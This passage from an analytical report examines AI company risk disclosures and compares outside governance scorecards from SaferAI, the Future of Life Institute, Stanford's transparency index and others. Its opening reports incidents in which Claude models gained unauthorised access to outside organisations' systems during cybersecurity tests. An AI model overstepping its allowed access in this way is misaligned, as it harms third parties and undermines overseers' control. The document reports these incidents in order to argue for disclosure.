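Events in the summer of 2026 provided good evidence for openness. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, which it might otherwise have done much later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations and encouraged other developers to run similar searches.

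That first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, which had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Other developers that work with the partner would want to know that, as would the partner's other customers.

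Disclosing a weakness can help attackers, but waiting until it is fixed often avoids this. Anthropic described its missing filters in August, about four months after it had fixed the problem. Weaknesses that a company can't fix are harder to handle, and their details are better shared only with regulators and assessors.

Commercial secrets are harder to deal with because they can stay valuable for years. Private reports let a few trusted people see the evidence, but everyone else has to take their word for it, as with METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic.

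Candour can also make a company look worse than its rivals. Anthropic got bad headlines for disclosing failures in its own safeguards, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable. The rivals probably haven't looked for such failures or haven't reported them, though they may have had none. If disclosure brings bad press every time, other companies will learn to say less, which is a good argument for requiring the same disclosures from all of them.

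Some reports seem written partly to reassure. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report promises "an honest accounting", but its foreword soon turns to clinics in Burkina Faso and a lawyer in India who began reading *Hamlet*. These are real benefits, but they don't help anyone judge the risk of a catastrophe. Companies are also tempted to reassure in their risk reports, though less obviously, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report suggests.

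Length is another problem. Mowshowitz found almost all of the August report's 186 pages meaningfully new, but he also found it hard to get through, and he reads such documents regularly. A legislator's assistant with an afternoon to spare will probably read the summary, where a company has the most freedom to choose its emphasis.

Companies could make their risk reports easier to compare by starting each one with a page of the same measures. The page might give the gap between the company's best internal and public models on a fixed set of tests, the share of training changes that a person reviewed, the number of safeguard failures since the last report and how long each went unnoticed, and the number of redactions for each reason. The company would still choose what to emphasise in the rest of the report, but a reader could see in a few minutes which of these measures had become worse since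 the last edition.

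## How existing arrangements score in outside assessments

Companies don't publish a common set of figures about their own governance, so outside researchers have built scorecards. These depend on a view of what good governance looks like. A 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was an early attempt to establish such a view.

### What experts wanted in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere to rate 50 statements about what developers should do. Fifty-one replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

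On average, 85.2% of survey respondents supported a given practice and 4.6% opposed it. No practice drew disagreement from more than 16.2% of respondents. Support was especially high for third-party model audits, at 98%. An internal audit team and a board risk committee were also on the list, but neither was among the five practices with the highest average ratings or the five with the lowest.

Experts were less supportive of letting rival companies scrutinise each other, which they rated 0.7 on average. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, a standard method for managing all of a company's risks together. Many AI experts were apparently still unfamiliar with the methods that other industries use.

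Staff at AI companies agreed more strongly than academics did, with average ratings of 1.54 and 1.16. That may partly be because the researchers picked people for their expertise in safety and governance and their willingness to answer. The median respondent also finished in 11 minutes, which left little time to consider what each practice would require. The survey is best treated as a record of what these respondents wanted in the spring of 2023.

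### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI measured how much of this kind of governance companies had put in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the safety frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They excluded system cards and research papers because companies vary greatly in how much they publish.

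They took their 65 criteria from Campos and colleagues' scheme, which some of them had written. Each criterion gets a score between 0%, for no mention at all, and 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A company that writes that it "may" do something scores lower than one that writes that it "will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

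Anthropic came first with 34% overall, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%.

For governance alone, the scores were:

- Anthropic 49%, G42 38% and OpenAI 35%;
- Microsoft 25%, NVIDIA 23% and Amazon 21%;
- Naver 18%, xAI 16% and Meta 15%;
- Google DeepMind 12%, Magic 10% and Cohere 7%.

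A company that copied the best existing provisions would score 75% on governance, compared with the median of 20%. This gap is wider than in any of the other three parts of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted governance practices that banks and nuclear operators have used for years, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This is plausible, since a company can set up a board committee in a few months without new research.

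The individual items show that the frameworks explain how managers decide much better than they explain who checks the managers. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to proceed or stop. But seven scored zero on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. Only Anthropic scored above 25% for an executive risk officer, and only G42 did so for a risk committee of senior managers. G42 also led on external auditors, with 90% for promising annual audits. Anthropic got 75% for promising roughly annual outside reviews, which covered only whether it had followed its procedures. All twelve scored zero on a promise not to interfere with outside assessors' findings.

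### How Naver reached 18%

Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for a board risk committee and 10% for external auditors. Under its framework, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision on a risky model. The table shows how these scores combine with the others in the governance score. Items within a group count equally, and the points are rounded.

| Group | Weight | Naver's items | Group score | Points |
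|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | Rules for proceeding or stopping 50%; risk owners, management committee and escalation 0% | 12.5% | 3.1 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | Advisory committee and central risk team 25% each; people who can challenge managers and reporting to the board 10% each; risk officer and risk tracking 0% | 11.7% | 2.3 |
| Audit | 20% | External auditors 10%; internal audit 0% | 5% | 1.0 |
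| Oversight | 20% | Board committee 90%; another body outside the board 0% | 45% | 9.0 |
| Culture | 10% | Leaders' stated commitment 25%; risk culture and speaking up 0% | 8.3% | 0.8 |
| Transparency | 5% | Describing its governance 75%; disclosing risks and sharing information 10% each | 31.7% | 1.6 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **17.9** |

Half of Naver's score comes from its board committee. But Naver's framework describes no internal audit and almost no system for reporting risks to the board, so the committee may make final decisions without being told about the risks involved. A weighted average doesn't reflect this weakness, because a high score on one item offsets a zero on another. If the committee's score were capped at the 10% given for risk reporting, Naver's total would fall to about 10%.

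The weights also affect the top of the ranking. Anthropic leads G42 by more than ten points, largely because G42 scored zero on oversight. Leaving out the oversight group and scaling up the other weights shrinks the lead to less than one point.

G42's high score also needs some caution because the paper discloses that SaferAI, which did the scoring, helped write G42's framework. A company advised by its assessor should be expected to score well. Stelling and colleagues add that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish, because they face less pressure to carry them out.

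### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, draws on evidence beyond the frameworks. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. Not every expert graded every area, and they could weight the indicators as they saw fit.

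Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. It also led on governance and accountability with a B, followed by OpenAI with a C, Google DeepMind with a C−, Meta with a D+ and Alibaba Cloud with a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F.

The name "governance" is slightly misleading for this area, because three of its four indicators cover whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers the company's legal structure. Audit and decision-making authority come under a separate area, safety frameworks, in which Anthropic got a B− and OpenAI a C+. In that area, reviewers criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind because it is unclear who can stop a deployment.

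Unlike a rating of frameworks alone, the index can take companies' conduct into account. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They were less sure how to assess DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

Some indicators measure a company's relations with the institute itself. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could run its safety work well and still disagree with that statement.

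### Transparency and kept promises

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures only how much companies disclose about their data, computing power, models and the effects of those models. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average fell to 40, from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed some of the indicators and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM doesn't build the most capable models, so its score is better evidence of good documentation than of control over catastrophic risk.

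In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the eight commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores depend on public evidence, so a company with excellent security would still score zero if it disclosed nothing about it.

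The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a framework before the French summit in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither Mistral nor Z.ai had a framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

A company may not follow the framework it publishes. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the limits in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, omitted those limits. Because they had appeared only in a draft, xAI could argue that it broke no promise, but the episode shows that assessing a framework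 requires checking when it changed as well as what changed.

None of these assessments tests the most important Seoul promise, to stop if the risks exceed the company's own thresholds. To test it, an outsider would need to see the risk estimates for models the company considered stopping.

### Why the ratings disagree

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index.

| Company | Governance score from Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade from the Future of Life Institute |
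|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− |

SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they rank the other three in opposite orders. xAI promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers, and SaferAI gave it 75% for a culture of speaking up. The institute's reviewers looked for a published whistleblowing policy and a good record, and xAI had not published a policy. Google DeepMind lost points with SaferAI for replacing the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" when it revised its framework in 2025. It did better with the institute, partly because it had supplied details of its whistleblowing policy.

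The ratings also cover different periods. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, while the institute's reviewers graded the company after it had dropped its promise to pause. The reviewers said this change had undermined frameworks across the industry, but they still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records whether a topic appears, and it finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. This is consistent with SaferAI's low scores, because a framework can describe a threshold vaguely. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less in SaferAI's assessment for defining thresholds in numbers.

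SaferAI and the institute's reviewers agree that thresholds are too vague, that executives usually make the final decisions, and that some companies have weakened their commitments. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two investigations had been separate. The reviewers assigned their own grades, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks.

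### What the scores cannot show

SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest score of the twelve companies during the eleven months when the company's biological weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms. Nobody could have discovered this by reading the framework. The institute's reviewers couldn't have known either, because their evidence only ran through June 2026 and Anthropic disclosed the problem in August.

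Stelling and colleagues accept that their method can overrate a company that makes detailed promises and breaks them, and underrate one that does good work without publicising it. They reply that their criteria cover practices a company ought to make public, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. This is a good defence of the low scores but not of the high ones, since a company may not keep its detailed promises. Even a promise it keeps may be inadequate, because SaferAI's researchers can credit a company for hiring auditors without knowing whether the auditors are any good.

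The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences in the evidence. It left out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it, so one of the most important controls has no direct effect on the grades.

SaferAI publishes the score and reasoning for each of its 780 combinations of company and criterion, so anyone who dislikes the weights can change them and recalculate. The institute defends letting experts emphasise what they consider critical, but admits that this makes the grades less consistent. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether every reviewer gave a company a C or some gave it an A and others an F.

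No rater has measured whether companies with higher scores have fewer incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both rankings, and both disclosed serious incidents in 2026. They also run some of the most capable models and may look harder for incidents, so their disclosures aren't evidence that good governance fails. A fair comparison would need incident counts collected in the same way at every company and adjusted for how heavily each one uses its models. California's anonymous yearly summaries won't provide this data. Even with good data, a single incident could reverse the result with only nine or twelve companies to compare.

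Stelling and colleagues state that they are assuming a link between better frameworks and lower risk, and suggest comparing written commitments with actual practice. Embedded assessors could start by picking one checkable promise from each framework, such as completing a particular test before release, and finding out whether the company kept it for its last five models. With enough companies, this would show whether those with high scores are more likely to keep their promises.
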